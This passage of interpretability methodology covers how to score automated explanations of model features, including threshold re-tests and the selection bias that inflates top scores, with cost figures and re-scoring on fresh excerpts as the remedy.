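The second draw should cover features on both sides of the threshold. If it covers only those that failed, some will pass by luck, while features that scored just above the threshold by luck will still count as passing. A sensible range is one standard error on either side, or about 0.07 for a 40-excerpt test.

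Full scoring is for features that a conclusion depends on, such as one that a paper names as the cause of a behaviour. Each of the five draws should include a new explanation, to show whether the meaning stays the same across draws. A conclusion about how the feature affects the output also needs an intervention test. Some features that fail the first score may still be good, and the team can estimate how many by auditing the rejects.

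### Reporting scores after selection

When a team picks the features with the highest scores, those scores overstate how good the features are. Features reach the top partly through quality and partly through luck. The luck doesn't carry over to a fresh test, so only a share *ρ* of their lead over the average should remain.

For detection on Pythia, the average score was about 0.62, and the top 10% of features would average about 0.72 on the excerpts used to select them. With a reliability of 0.178, the same features would average about 0.64 on new excerpts, losing more than 80% of their apparent lead over the average.

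Choosing among explanations has the same effect. If ten explanations of a feature all have a true score of 0.75 and each gets its own 20-excerpt test, the highest score will average about 0.90. With 100 excerpts per test it will average about 0.82, and with 200 about 0.80. Testing all ten on the same excerpts reduces the bias, because their scores then share some of the same random error, but doesn't remove it.

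The remedy is to score the final choices once more, on excerpts that weren't used to write or select the explanations, and report that result. For the top 440 features of the example shortlist, a 100-excerpt detection test would cost $2.59. New excerpts don't correct a scorer's biases, such as one toward short explanations, so a different scorer or a few human ratings would make the final figure more convincing. If the team drops more features after seeing the new scores, the remaining features need another test on new excerpts.
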